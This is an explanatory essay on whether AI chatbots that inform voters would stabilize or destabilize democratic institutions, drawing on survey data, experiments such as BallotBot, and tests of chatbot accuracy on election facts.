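# Would AI Advisors That Reduce Voter Ignorance Stabilize or Destabilize Democratic Institutions?

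## What voters do not know, and what an AI advisor could change

An AI advisor is a chatbot that a voter asks about parties, candidates, issues or how to vote. Most voters know little about the choices in front of them, and these chatbots answer within seconds at almost no charge. Political scientists have argued since the 1940s about how much voter ignorance matters. Some say democracy works badly without informed citizens, while others say voters get by on party labels and other shortcuts, and that more information would change less than reformers hope. Chatbots make this argument practical and raise the further question of whether better-informed voters would make democratic institutions more stable or put new strain on them.

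### How researchers measure political knowledge

Political knowledge means correct beliefs about parties, candidates, policies and institutions. Researchers usually measure it with a short quiz inside a survey, and the political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter developed a widely used American version. In 1989 they tested 42 factual questions by telephone on 610 adults, after asking 111 colleagues what an average citizen ought to know. Delli Carpini and Keeter (1993), in *Measuring Political Knowledge*, found that people who knew about one aspect of national politics tended to know about the others, so a short test can replace a long one. They recommended five questions: what office a named politician (the current vice president) holds, who decides whether a law is constitutional, how large a majority Congress needs to override a presidential veto, which party has the most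 seats in the House of Representatives, and which party is more conservative. In the 1989 survey, 96% knew how long a presidential term lasts and 74% could name the vice president, but only 34% knew the veto majority and 25% could name their senators.

Delli Carpini's later review, *An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics* (2005), drew on a much larger set of questions, more than 2,000 from half a century of surveys. Only four in ten of those questions were answered correctly by a majority of respondents. On a 50-question quiz, the average American scored about 50%. The best-informed 30% got more than seven in ten right, the least-informed 30% got about one in four right, and the gaps follow income and race closely. Facts that bear directly on a vote can be less widely known than facts about institutions. In a 1992 survey of likely voters, 86% knew the name of President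 Bush's dog, while 15% knew that both presidential candidates favored the death penalty.

These levels have changed little over the decades. Delli Carpini and Keeter (1991), in *Stability and Change in the U.S. Public's Knowledge of Politics*, repeated fourteen questions that Gallup had asked between 1945 and 1957. By 1989 the share of correct answers had risen by 4 to 15 points on eight questions, fallen by 5 to 10 points on three, and stayed within a point on the rest. Americans had much more schooling by then, and after adjusting for education, knowledge had declined on most questions. The Pew Research Center later found that 69% could name Dick Cheney as vice president, compared with 74% for Dan Quayle in 1989, and that knowledge had changed little overall despite new formats for news. Rozansky (2026), in *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government*, reports that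 65% of 1,034 adults named all three branches in August 2026, the same share as in 2024, and that 9% named all five rights in the First Amendment.

Question format also affects how ignorant people look in surveys. In that August survey, 29% named freedom of the press when asked to list First Amendment rights unaided. But St. Aubin (2026), in *How much do Americans know about the First Amendment?*, reports that about half correctly identified press freedom as a First Amendment guarantee. Part of the gap probably reflects the difference between recalling a fact and recognizing it.

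A more serious criticism is that quizzes test instant recall, while voters need to be able to find things out. *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*, a 2008 paper by Prior and Lupia, reports an experiment on this point. Shortly before the 2004 presidential election, they put 14 questions to over 1,200 Americans through an internet survey. A control group had one minute per question. Other groups got a dollar for each correct answer, 24 hours to finish, or both. The control group averaged 4.5 correct answers, the paid group 5.0 and the group with a day 5.4, according to the political science site Good Authority. Prior and Lupia concluded that standard surveys underestimate people's capacity for informed decisions, which seems right, but the gain was small. With a full day and an internet connection, the average respondent still missed more than eight questions. Searching is far easier now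 than in 2004, but access to answers does not seem to have been the main obstacle for most of these people.

### Rational ignorance

The best-known explanation dates from 1957. The economist Anthony Downs, in *Economic Theory of Political Action*, treated political information like any other purchase: a person acquires it only while the expected return exceeds the cost. A voter who thinks this way learns only if

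p × B > C

where p is the chance that this one vote decides the election, B is the value to the voter of getting the better government instead of the worse one, and C is the cost of learning enough to tell them apart.

A week before the 2008 US presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated p in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* For each state, they multiplied the chance that it would be necessary for an electoral college win by the chance that its vote would be tied if so. The result was about one in ten million in the states where a vote counted most, such as New Mexico and Virginia, and one in 60 million for the average American voter.

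If p is one in ten million, the more favorable figure, and the better government is worth $10,000 to the voter, then p × B is a tenth of a cent. For someone who values time at $20 an hour, that pays for less than a fifth of a second of reading. A minute of reading costs this person 33 cents, so B would have to exceed $3.3 million to justify it. Even this calculation overstates the value of learning, because it assumes that the voter would otherwise have chosen wrongly.

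Downs concluded that most citizens who stay ignorant of politics are behaving sensibly, because one vote counts for so little among millions. Economists call this rational ignorance. But it is bad for the electorate as a whole. If most people knew which policies served them, governments would have to follow those policies to avoid defeat, and the uninformed would gain as much as the informed. Everyone therefore has a reason to leave the studying to others. Downs made exceptions for people who enjoy following politics, expect a very close race, want to influence how others vote, or lobby.

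The calculation comes out differently for a voter who cares about everyone else. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), argued that in a single-level election whose outcome is open, p, the chance that one vote is decisive, cannot fall much below one divided by the number of voters. The benefit to the whole population grows with the electorate, which roughly offsets the fall in p. If the better government is worth $10 a person to 300 million people, the total is $3 billion, and a one-in-ten-million chance of securing it is worth $300, enough to pay for several evenings of study. Rational ignorance is therefore a claim about voters who consider their own gain. Low quiz scores fit that claim, but they fit lack of interest just as well.

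### What cheaper answers change

An AI advisor lowers C but does not change p. If a chatbot cuts an hour of research to two minutes, C falls from $20 to about 67 cents for the voter in the example, which is still more than 600 times the return. C cannot fall to zero, because the voter still has to read the answer, relate it to their own interests and perhaps check it. Downs noted that even free data take time to absorb. A later formal model, *The Politics of Attention* (2018), models the cost as μ × I, where I is the reduction in the voter's uncertainty and μ is the cost of attention per unit of reduction. A good chatbot may well reduce μ, but it has no obvious way to increase the return on a private vote.

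Cheap answers therefore don't necessarily create demand, and the evidence so far suggests that demand is modest. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports a small trial in which $199.74 of advertising produced 55 conversations with a political chatbot. Each conversation cost about five cents to run, so finding a willing person cost more than fifty times as much as answering one. The chatbot was designed to persuade, and people might be more willing to talk to a neutral one. But demand also seems modest in ordinary use. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million conversations, and most of it was practical requests. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) also cites research showing that many people avoid political content when they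 can.

A chatbot could still have some effect. People who follow politics for pleasure or from a sense of duty already spend time on it, and a chatbot would let them learn more in that time. Voters also learn a good deal without trying, from conversation and from news they happen to come across, which Downs called the stream of "free" information. Delli Carpini recounts that in 1956 and 1960, when the two parties differed little on federal aid to minorities, about 20% of Americans saw the Democrats as the more liberal party on the issue. By 1964 and 1968, when the parties were far apart, 50 to 60% did. Few of those people can have researched the question; the difference had become hard to miss. A chatbot that waits for a question adds little to this stream, so it should first help people who are already curious about politics, unless the subject comes up while others are using it for something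 else.

### Three kinds of advisor

The help a voter gets from a few minutes of effort depends on the tool. A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, takes questions on any subject in the user's own words. It composes answers from patterns in its training text, often with the help of a web search. The voter can ask follow-up questions or request a simpler explanation. But the answer may change with the wording of the question or when the model is updated, and an outsider cannot easily work out why the chatbot gave it.

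A grounded chatbot answers from a fixed set of trusted documents, such as an official voter guide or the parties' manifestos. The software typically looks up the relevant passages, and the language model uses them to write a reply. The reply can still contain mistakes, but a reader can check it against the documents. The chatbot cannot answer questions that the documents don't cover.

The voting advice application (VAA) is older than either and needs no language model. It is a website where voters mark how far they agree or disagree with a list of policy statements, and a published formula compares their answers with the parties' positions. One simple formula adds up the differences. If a voter answers 5, 2 and 4 on a five-point scale, a party at 4, 2 and 5 is two points away and a party at 1, 4 and 4 is six points away, so the site ranks the first party higher. Anyone can check the arithmetic,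 but choosing the statements takes judgment, and a voter who does not understand one usually has nobody to ask. Some designs try to fill that gap. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) studied a VAA chatbot, and participants overwhelmingly preferred its tone and language. Making learning more enjoyable could matter more than making it take less time or effort, since Downs lists enjoyment among the reasons people become informed at all.

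### What stability means

Democratic stability is the likelihood that elections keep deciding who governs, under rules that both winners and losers obey. A democracy can be stable even when results swing widely from one election to the next. If a government loses in a landslide and leaves office, that is a sign of stability, whereas a country that reelects the same party for decades may look calm while nobody knows whether that party would ever hand over power. Stability is also distinct from the quality of voters' decisions, since people can choose badly by their own standards for years under rules that everyone respects.

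History suggests that democracies can be stable even when voters know little about politics. Delli Carpini quotes a 1954 study of American voters in which Berelson, Lazarsfeld and McPhee thought it remarkable "that democracies have survived through the centuries" with citizens so far from the textbook ideal. Delli Carpini also reports that better-informed people are more accepting of democratic norms such as tolerance, which is a reason to expect knowledge to help. But they also tend to be richer and more active in politics, so the correlation is not enough to show that informing people makes them more tolerant.

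Downs argued that a democracy's stability depends on how voters' opinions are spread from left to right. If most voters stand near the middle, two competing parties move toward each other and a change of government alters little. If voters gather near the two ends, the parties stay apart, and half the country always finds the government's policies repugnant. Downs expected the losing side to revolt if it kept losing, and he expected social chaos if the parties took turns in power. His model does not separate policy instability from the collapse of democratic institutions, although sharp changes of policy do not by themselves end elections. It still suggests that accurate information from an AI advisor could stabilize a democracy by showing voters that they stand closer to the other party than they thought, or destabilize it by showing them how far away that party is.

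*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes AI's effects on citizens' ability to make informed choices from its effects on the principles of democracy itself, and allows that the first could lead to the second. For AI advisors, this would usually take several steps. Voters have to ask questions and get answers sound enough to learn from. What they learn has to change some votes, which is doubtful if the critics of the folk theory of democracy (the view that voters hold policy preferences and elections turn them into government policy) are right. Those votes, or the prospect of them, have to change what parties offer and how they govern. The defeated side then has to accept the result, which political scientists call losers' consent. The effect can shrink at each step. If a fifth of voters ask, half of them learn something relevant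 and a tenth of those switch, one vote in a hundred changes, which would decide only a close race. Some effects don't require every step. A party may rewrite its platform because it expects voters to check it, and a false answer about how officials count ballots could damage trust in a result without changing any votes.

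## Who asks chatbots about elections, and what they learn

In a survey of 5,273 American adults conducted from October 12 to 18, 2026, two to three weeks before the midterm elections, 8% said they were using AI chatbots to find information about the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). About half of American adults now use chatbots, so most of those who could easily have asked about the elections were not doing so.

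Those who did ask mostly wanted facts. According to a news report on the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of them looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked things they had heard or read, and 65% looked for details of candidates' lives and careers. Forty percent wanted practical information about registering or voting. The same share, about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. Only 427 respondents used chatbots for election information, so the percentages for this group have a margin of error of almost six points. Even with that margin, few Americans were asking a chatbot how to vote. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, 63% said they were not comfortable doing so.

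### Why polls give different figures

A British survey from two years earlier found a higher number. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13% of eligible voters, or 32% of chatbot users, had used a chatbot to look for political information relevant to their vote. The survey questioned 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the UK general election of July 4, 2024.

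The question was broader than that description suggests. Respondents said whether they had gone to a chatbot in the last four weeks for information or advice on "UK current affairs or political issues", with the election as one example. Someone who had only asked about the war in Ukraine could say yes. The same respondents also marked, on a list of sources from television to podcasts, which ones they had used to find out about politics or current affairs over the same four weeks. Only 9% marked AI chatbots. A small change in the question therefore lowered the British figure from 13% to 9%, close to the American 8%. The timing also differed, since the British had already voted when they answered, while some Americans may have put off their research until the last days of the campaign.

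Answer scales can change the total even more. In 2025 Pew Research Center asked Americans how often they got news from chatbots, and 2% said often, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never. The share of users is 25% if people who answered "rarely" are counted and 9% if they aren't. Verasight found that 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% have done it at least occasionally. This is consistent with the 8%, because a person can ask a chatbot about a Supreme Court ruling and never ask about the midterms.

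*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 poll in which 15% of registered voters expected to get information from chatbots when they voted in the fall. People can easily state such plans and not follow through, and registered voters are probably more interested in elections than adults in general. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* puts current use at 10 to 15% of Americans, based on recent surveys, which is somewhat above the October figure.

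All of these questions miss people who read AI-written answers without opening a chatbot. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports that 60% of US adults read the automated summaries at the top of search results. A voter who searches for a candidate on Google and reads the summary has received AI-written information about the election, but would probably tell a pollster that they had not used a chatbot. Judging by these numbers, it seems that roughly one adult in ten deliberately asks a chatbot about an election, and that several times as many come across AI text about it while searching.

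### Whether the least informed ask

AI advisors can reduce ignorance most if the people who know least consult them, but these people have not been the main users of older tools. *A Global Voting Advice Application for the US Election* notes that up to half of the Dutch electorate consults certain voting advice applications, but that young, highly educated men with a strong interest in politics are overrepresented among users. Similarly, people with limited political knowledge are the least likely to use voter guides, according to Stanford Impact Labs.

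Chatbots may do better. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters* argues that a party platform is hard to use without some prior knowledge, whereas a chatbot can start from what the user knows and wants to ask. Many people also already have a chatbot open for other purposes, so they don't need to find a political website.

The demographic evidence is mildly encouraging, because chatbots may be reaching some groups that score lower on political quizzes. Delli Carpini found that knowledge gaps in the United States follow race and income, and the voters who planned in May to use chatbots for election information were disproportionately young and Black, Hispanic or Asian. In the October survey, 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those 50 and over. But these users may not be typical of their groups. A 25-year-old who asks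 a chatbot about House candidates could easily be the most politically interested of their friends. Quizzing users and non-users of the same age and education would give much better evidence.

*BallotBot*, an experiment in California by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, provides more direct evidence of who returns to such a tool. The researchers gave 732 voters a chatbot that answered questions about a ballot measure, told them they could keep using it for the next few days, and sent everyone a reminder with a link. About one in seven returned within the week. They were older than the rest (42 on average, against 38), more likely to follow traditional media (51% against 39%) and much less likely to be Republicans (4% against 18%). They were about as likely to have known about the measure beforehand (58% against 57%). Only about a hundred people returned, so the details are uncertain, but nothing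 here suggests that the least informed were the keenest to learn more.

### Chatbots compared with web search

After their survey, Luettgau and colleagues ran randomized trials with a total of 2,858 British adults. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale. Each person then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) and others used an ordinary search engine. The two topics each person did not research served as a baseline.

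People came to believe true statements more and false ones less, and research made this improvement larger on the topics they had looked into. The extra improvement was 0.26 on the study's statistical scale. It was almost the same for chatbots and search, and it held for each of the three model families. Chatbot users also finished slightly sooner, in about 18 minutes on average compared with 20 for search users.

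The paper's title claims that chatbots were as effective as search, which is a little stronger than the data allow. The researchers decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. To show equivalence convincingly, the whole interval would have to fit inside the negligible range, but it extends past both ends. The trial makes a large difference unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Relative to the gain of 0.26 from doing research at all, chatbot users may have learned between about a third less and half more than searchers.

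The answer key also has errors. It counts the statement that renewables provide 50% of UK energy as true, but that figure is roughly right for electricity and far too high for energy as a whole. It counts as false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, although some had claimed this. Participants who researched these points carefully would have lost marks. These errors affect both groups, so they probably didn't favor either tool, but they would make a real difference between the tools harder to detect.

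In a separate trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues tried to make the chatbot worse by telling GPT-4o either to agree with users and flatter them, or to argue for a randomly chosen side using only accurate information. Neither change made a detectable difference to what people learned, compared with a group that used GPT-4o with its normal instructions. One possible reason is that participants were checking factual claims, which leaves a flattering chatbot less room to mislead than a conversation about values would.

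Doing research also moved participants' opinions somewhat in a progressive direction, by about the same amount with chatbots as with search, but did not measurably change their trust in politicians, experts or the media. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body where most of the researchers worked, acknowledges in its summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, that the sessions were short and that nobody tracked participants over the long term.

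### A grounded chatbot compared with a voter guide

The California experiment instead compared a chatbot with the state's official voter guide. The 144-page guide, which the state sent to voters before the November 2024 election, had four or five pages on each ballot measure. Ash and colleagues built BallotBot, a chatbot that answered from this guide and ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from July 2024. In October they recruited 1,463 Californians online and assigned each of them to one of three measures: raising the minimum wage to $18 an hour, allowing more rent control, or increasing penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half could consult BallotBot, and the other half a digital copy of the guide.

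Everyone then took a five-question multiple-choice quiz, with the chatbot or the guide in the same window, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers on the first page or two of the guide, and the other three were in-depth, with answers further on.

| | Official guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions correct | 82% | 81% |
| In-depth questions correct | 76% | 89% |
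| Seconds per basic question | 53 | 58 |
| Seconds per in-depth question | 68 | 61 |
| Correct a week later, without either source | 66% | 66% |

On in-depth questions, BallotBot raised accuracy by 13.7 percentage points, or 18% of the guide group's score, and cut the error rate by more than half. On basic questions it made no difference to accuracy and took slightly longer, which makes sense if the answer was already near the top of the page. The time saved on in-depth questions is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analyzed the logarithm of the time, which gives less weight to very slow answers.

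Participants sent BallotBot about 6,800 messages, and in more than a third of them they pasted in a quiz question. The quiz therefore largely measured whether the software could find the right passage. That is useful to know about a voting tool, but it is a weak measure of people's political knowledge.

Ash and colleagues also found that BallotBot cut overconfidence on in-depth questions, meaning certainty about a wrong answer, by about half. They interpret this as participants judging their own performance better. But wrong answers also fell by about half, which could explain the drop without any improvement in self-knowledge. The result still matters for voting, since fewer people confidently held a false belief while they had the tool.

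To measure the effort of learning, which is central to rational ignorance, the researchers also asked people how much money they would want for answering one more question, under rules that rewarded an honest reply. The average was about 45 cents in both groups. Among people who had just seen their quiz score, BallotBot lowered the amount by 6 cents for those who had known little about the measure and by 12 cents for those without a college degree. It had no such effect among people who had not seen their score. A chatbot may therefore make learning feel easier for the people who find it hardest, provided that they have some evidence that it works for them. This advantage may not extend to every group. Jaidka and Furniturewala report in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* that searching for news through a chatbot can widen the gender gap in political knowledge.

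The BallotBot group also showed signs of more curiosity. At the end of the survey, 12% of them clicked on a link to another ballot measure, compared with 7% of the guide group. When people looked up a question of their own, BallotBot users spent 44 seconds, compared with 25 for the guide group, but were no more likely to find the answer. The extra time could reflect interest or just a slower search.

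A week later, 1,169 of the participants answered three more questions without the chatbot or the guide. Both groups got 66% right. After the election, 913 people reported how they had voted, and BallotBot had no clear effect on turnout or on support for the measures. The estimates for support are too imprecise to support firm conclusions. For rent control, for example, support was an estimated 9 points higher among BallotBot users, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

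### Learning where parties stand

Voters decide on one policy in a ballot measure, but in most elections they choose between parties. Three political scientists, Yamil Velez, Semra Sevi and Donald Green, tested a chatbot for helping voters make that choice and published their results in *PNAS* in December 2025. They ran three experiments with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who did not identify with a party (Macdonald 2026). The largest had 2,000 participants and took place close to the 2024 election.

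The chatbot was a conversational VAA that focused on the issues each user named as priorities and based its answers on party platforms, speeches and voter guides. An early version of the paper, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), says the researchers chose young adults because traditional VAAs may mostly attract engaged people whose views are already well formed, and they wanted to reach others.

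Participants' knowledge of where the parties stand rose by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and by about 4 points on other issues. They learned mainly what they had asked about. A standard political quiz, with the same questions for everyone, would miss much of this gain. Yet a voter who cares about housing probably has more use for the parties' housing policies than for the size of the majority needed to override a veto.

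The new knowledge had little effect on which party people preferred or how they intended to vote. This is somewhat surprising, since people without a party should be the easiest to persuade. Sevi suggested to Macdonald that the polarized climate in the United States may have put young people off both parties, and plans to repeat the work in Canada. Or many of the participants may have avoided the parties for reasons unrelated to policy, in which case understanding the policies better would not have changed their minds.

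### Having an answer at hand and remembering it

BallotBot users scored 86% over all five questions while they could consult the chatbot, and guide readers scored 78% while they could consult the guide. A week later, without either source, both groups scored 66%. The chatbot's advantage therefore lasted only as long as people could consult it. Both groups may still have learned something, but the experiment had no group that saw neither source, so it cannot show how much of the 66% came from the first session.

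BallotBot users who returned to it during the week scored 9 points higher on the second quiz than those who did not. People who returned to the guide had no such advantage on the quiz, but an AI model rated their explanations of how they meant to vote more highly. Both groups chose to return, so they may have been more motivated to begin with. Still, it seems plausible that reading several pages of argument helps a person build a case, while quick answers help with individual facts.

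Whether memory matters depends partly on where people vote. California mails a ballot to every registered voter, so people can fill it in at home with a chatbot open. For them, the result from the first quiz is the relevant one. California's 2024 ballot had ten statewide measures, and few people could have remembered the details of all ten. Elsewhere, voters may have to decide in a polling place where phone use is banned, as it is in Texas.

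Even there, a voter does not need to remember much. Someone who has read about rent control and decided against it has to remember only the decision, or write it down. They can forget the share of Californians who live under local rent control and still vote the way their research led them to. They would score as uninformed on a quiz a week later, so memory tests can understate how much information contributed to a vote. Prior and Lupia made a similar point about surveys that reward instant recall.

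Memory matters more between elections, when citizens judge governments by comparing what they do with what they promised. A person who has forgotten a promise will not think to look it up. Citizens also need some knowledge to notice an odd claim in the news or in a chatbot's reply. Voters who consult AI advisors on voting day and then forget the answers could make better choices without becoming any better at watching the people they elect. They would also depend heavily on the tool being right that day, because they would have little knowledge of their own to catch its mistakes.

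### What tests of 2024 models can show

Much stronger models have since replaced those used in the British and Californian experiments, so the results are a poor guide to how accurate chatbots are now. States United's *AI and Elections*, a test of ChatGPT and Google AI before the 2026 midterms, found that accuracy was improving, but that answers to common voter questions were still incomplete and inconsistent. A better model would probably beat BallotBot, but BallotBot users already got 89% of the in-depth questions right, so even a perfect chatbot could add only 11 points. BallotBot also failed to answer about one message in nine, often because the material it had retrieved lacked the relevant information. A stronger model might search the guide better, but it could not retrieve information that is not in the guide.

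Search has also changed since Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with search engines. They note that most search engines now add AI summaries and newer chatbots can search the web, so a repeat of the trial today would compare two much more similar tools. Neither was far ahead in 2024, but we can't tell from that finding whether both have since improved, or whether a wrong answer now reaches people through either one.

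The type of chatbot matters as much as its age. BallotBot and the party-position chatbot were both grounded in specific sources, as was the voter guide in *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026). The chatbots that Americans named in surveys are general-purpose. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI tools for elections would ideally rely on a curated and verified database, but the newspaper noted that existing tools pull data from across the internet. The British trial comes closest to ordinary use among the experiments described here, and its chatbots did about as well as a search engine. The chatbot in California had a clear advantage, but it was compared with a long document that many voters do not read in full.

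The findings about people should stay valid longer than those about software. Participants forgot details within a week, seldom returned to a free tool, and did not change parties after learning where the parties stood. A more accurate model would not obviously change this. The experiments probably overstate how much interest voters would show on their own, since the researchers recruited volunteers, gave them a topic and, in California, paid them for correct answers. The California sample was also well educated, and more than three quarters of it had used AI before.

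Changing how chatbots behave could matter more than making them more accurate. The chatbots in these experiments responded only when users asked questions. An assistant that remembers which issues a user cares about and mentions an upcoming election while helping with something else might reach people who would never have asked, and it might bring up the subject often enough for them to remember some of the answers.

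## Errors and political slant in AI voting advice

A chatbot can give voters wrong information about how to vote, such as an incorrect registration deadline. It can also misreport a party's positions or recommend a party that suits a voter less well than another. These errors have different causes, so fixing one won't necessarily fix the others. For example, a chatbot that reports every deadline and manifesto correctly could still recommend the same party to too many people.

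### Facts about voting

Several groups tested chatbots on election facts before the 2026 elections in Britain and the United States. For *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026), the British think tank Demos asked five services about 75 questions each on three Scottish constituencies, all on one day six weeks before the Scottish Parliament election of May 7. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models 15 practical questions about voting in each of ten American states, in English and Spanish. States United tested ChatGPT and Google AI twice, collecting 497 answers and then 402. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR story, reports that a consultancy tested seven services in October for an American nonprofit.

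| Where and when | Services or models | Answers with wrong or outdated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Six US states, September–October 2025 | ChatGPT, Google AI | 8% and 7% |
| Three US states, January–February 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | 0% |
| Scotland, March 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok, Replika | 34% |
| Ten US states, June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
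| United States, October 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google AI Mode, Google AI Overviews | 14% |

The choice of questions probably explains much of this range. States United asked routine questions about registration, dates and polling places. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states with new, disputed or complicated rules, so their error rate is probably higher than the national rate. Demos asked about individual constituencies, for which chatbots have less information. The errors it found included an invented candidate, a made-up expenses scandal and a wrong election date, as Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* (2026) reports.

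The chatbots' ranking also changes from test to test. In Scotland, ChatGPT made errors in 46% of its answers, Gemini in 22% and Grok in 9%, according to *A Scottish Post* (Robinson, 2026). (Replika, a companion chatbot that few people would use for research, did worst, with 56%.) But in the June test of American states, GPT-5.5 came first, answering 89% of the English questions accurately and completely, while Grok did so for only 66%. Voters therefore can't protect themselves just by choosing the chatbot that did best in a recent test.

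De la Fuente and colleagues traced many of the errors to rules that had changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that Pennsylvania could not reject a mail ballot just because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong. All six models gave the old rule in at least one of the two languages. Arizona law now gives voters five calendar days after the election to fix a signature problem, but five of the six models counted business days. No model scored above 70% in Arizona, which suggests the correct information was hard for any of them to find. In North Carolina the scores ranged from 27% to 87%, so the information was available and some models used it much better than others.

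An accurate answer can also mislead by leaving something out. States United found no false statements in its second round, but ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 89% of its answers about who was running for governor. An omitted candidate loses a chance to win the voter over. In the June test, another 16% of the English answers were correct but lacked something the voter might need, such as a deadline.

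anchorchange, in *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, reports that 90% of chatbot answers about the midterms had a material flaw, based on a study by the evaluation company Forum AI. That figure includes partisan lean and poor choice of sources as well as factual errors. Nearly 36% of answers had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports on a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides with error rates "as high as 48 percent", which is the worst result, not the average. The errors could still be serious. A Washington Post investigation found fictional races and wrong congressional districts in such guides, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026).

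Accuracy seems to have improved since early 2024, when testers in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One model claimed that Californians could vote by text message. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but most of the later error rates are far lower. When asked leading questions about election fraud, the models in the June test also refuted the false claim in 91% of English answers and endorsed it in about 1%.

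### What parties stand for

No office publishes a complete list of what every party wants, the way an election office publishes the correct deadline. The closest thing in Germany is the Wahl-O-Mat, an official voting advice application (VAA) for which the parties themselves state whether they agree with a list of proposals. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 39 models could predict 4,788 of these positions, from 64 parties and four federal elections, without looking anything up. The best two models got 67% right. A model that always answered "agree" would have got 47.5%.

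This was a harsh test, because the elections went back to 2013 and many of the 64 parties were tiny. Most of the top-ranked models were also older, so the result may not hold for the newest ones. One of the two winners was GPT-4o mini, the small model behind BallotBot, which did well in California using the official voter guide. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that access to good documents can matter more than a model's size.

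Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested how AI models answer when their source documents are imperfect. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash passages stating German and Dutch parties' positions, and asked where each party stood. In some versions they removed the relevant passage, made it vague, or added a conflicting passage from an opposing party. Other AI models marked the answers for faithfulness to the text, impartiality, and whether their confidence fitted the evidence. For the German parties, the average mark was 97% with clear evidence, 86% with none, 85% with vague evidence and 80% with contradictory evidence. These marks are not the share of correct answers, and no human checked the marking.

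The models mostly failed by not admitting doubt. When German passages contradicted each other, GPT and Qwen often adopted whichever came first. When the passage was missing, Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged the gap but sometimes then answered from memory. Those answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. Peters and colleagues count this as a fault, but many voters would reasonably prefer a warning and a usually correct answer to no answer. Answers from memory would be less reliable after a party had changed its position.

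All three models also softened parties' language, most noticeably for the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke. A voter who reads the softened version may think the parties are closer than they are, even if each policy summary is accurate.

### Measuring a recommendation

To recommend a party, a chatbot also has to decide which one fits the voter best. Political scientists call the fit between a voter's policy views and those of the party the voter supports voter-party congruence. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, calculated it for 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. In a survey, these people had placed themselves from 1 to 11 on three issues and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The formula is

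congruence = −Σ w × |x − z|

where x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position according to a survey of experts, w is the importance of the issue to the voter, and Σ means adding up the results for the three issues. Perfect agreement gives zero, and disagreement makes the score more negative.

Here is an invented voter with two invented parties:

| Issue | Voter | Importance | Party A | Party B |
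|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services (11 = more services) | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Immigration (11 = more restriction) | 7 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Climate (11 = economic growth first) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

For Party A, the distances are 1, 3 and 1, so congruence is −(5 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1) = −14. For Party B, they are 4, 0 and 1, so it is −(5 × 4 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 1) = −23. Party A is the better match by 9 points. But if the voter gave immigration an importance of 5 and taxes a 2, Party A would score −20 and Party B −11, and the recommendation would switch to Party B even though the voter's opinions hadn't changed. A chatbot that misjudges a voter's priorities can therefore recommend the wrong party even if it has every position right.

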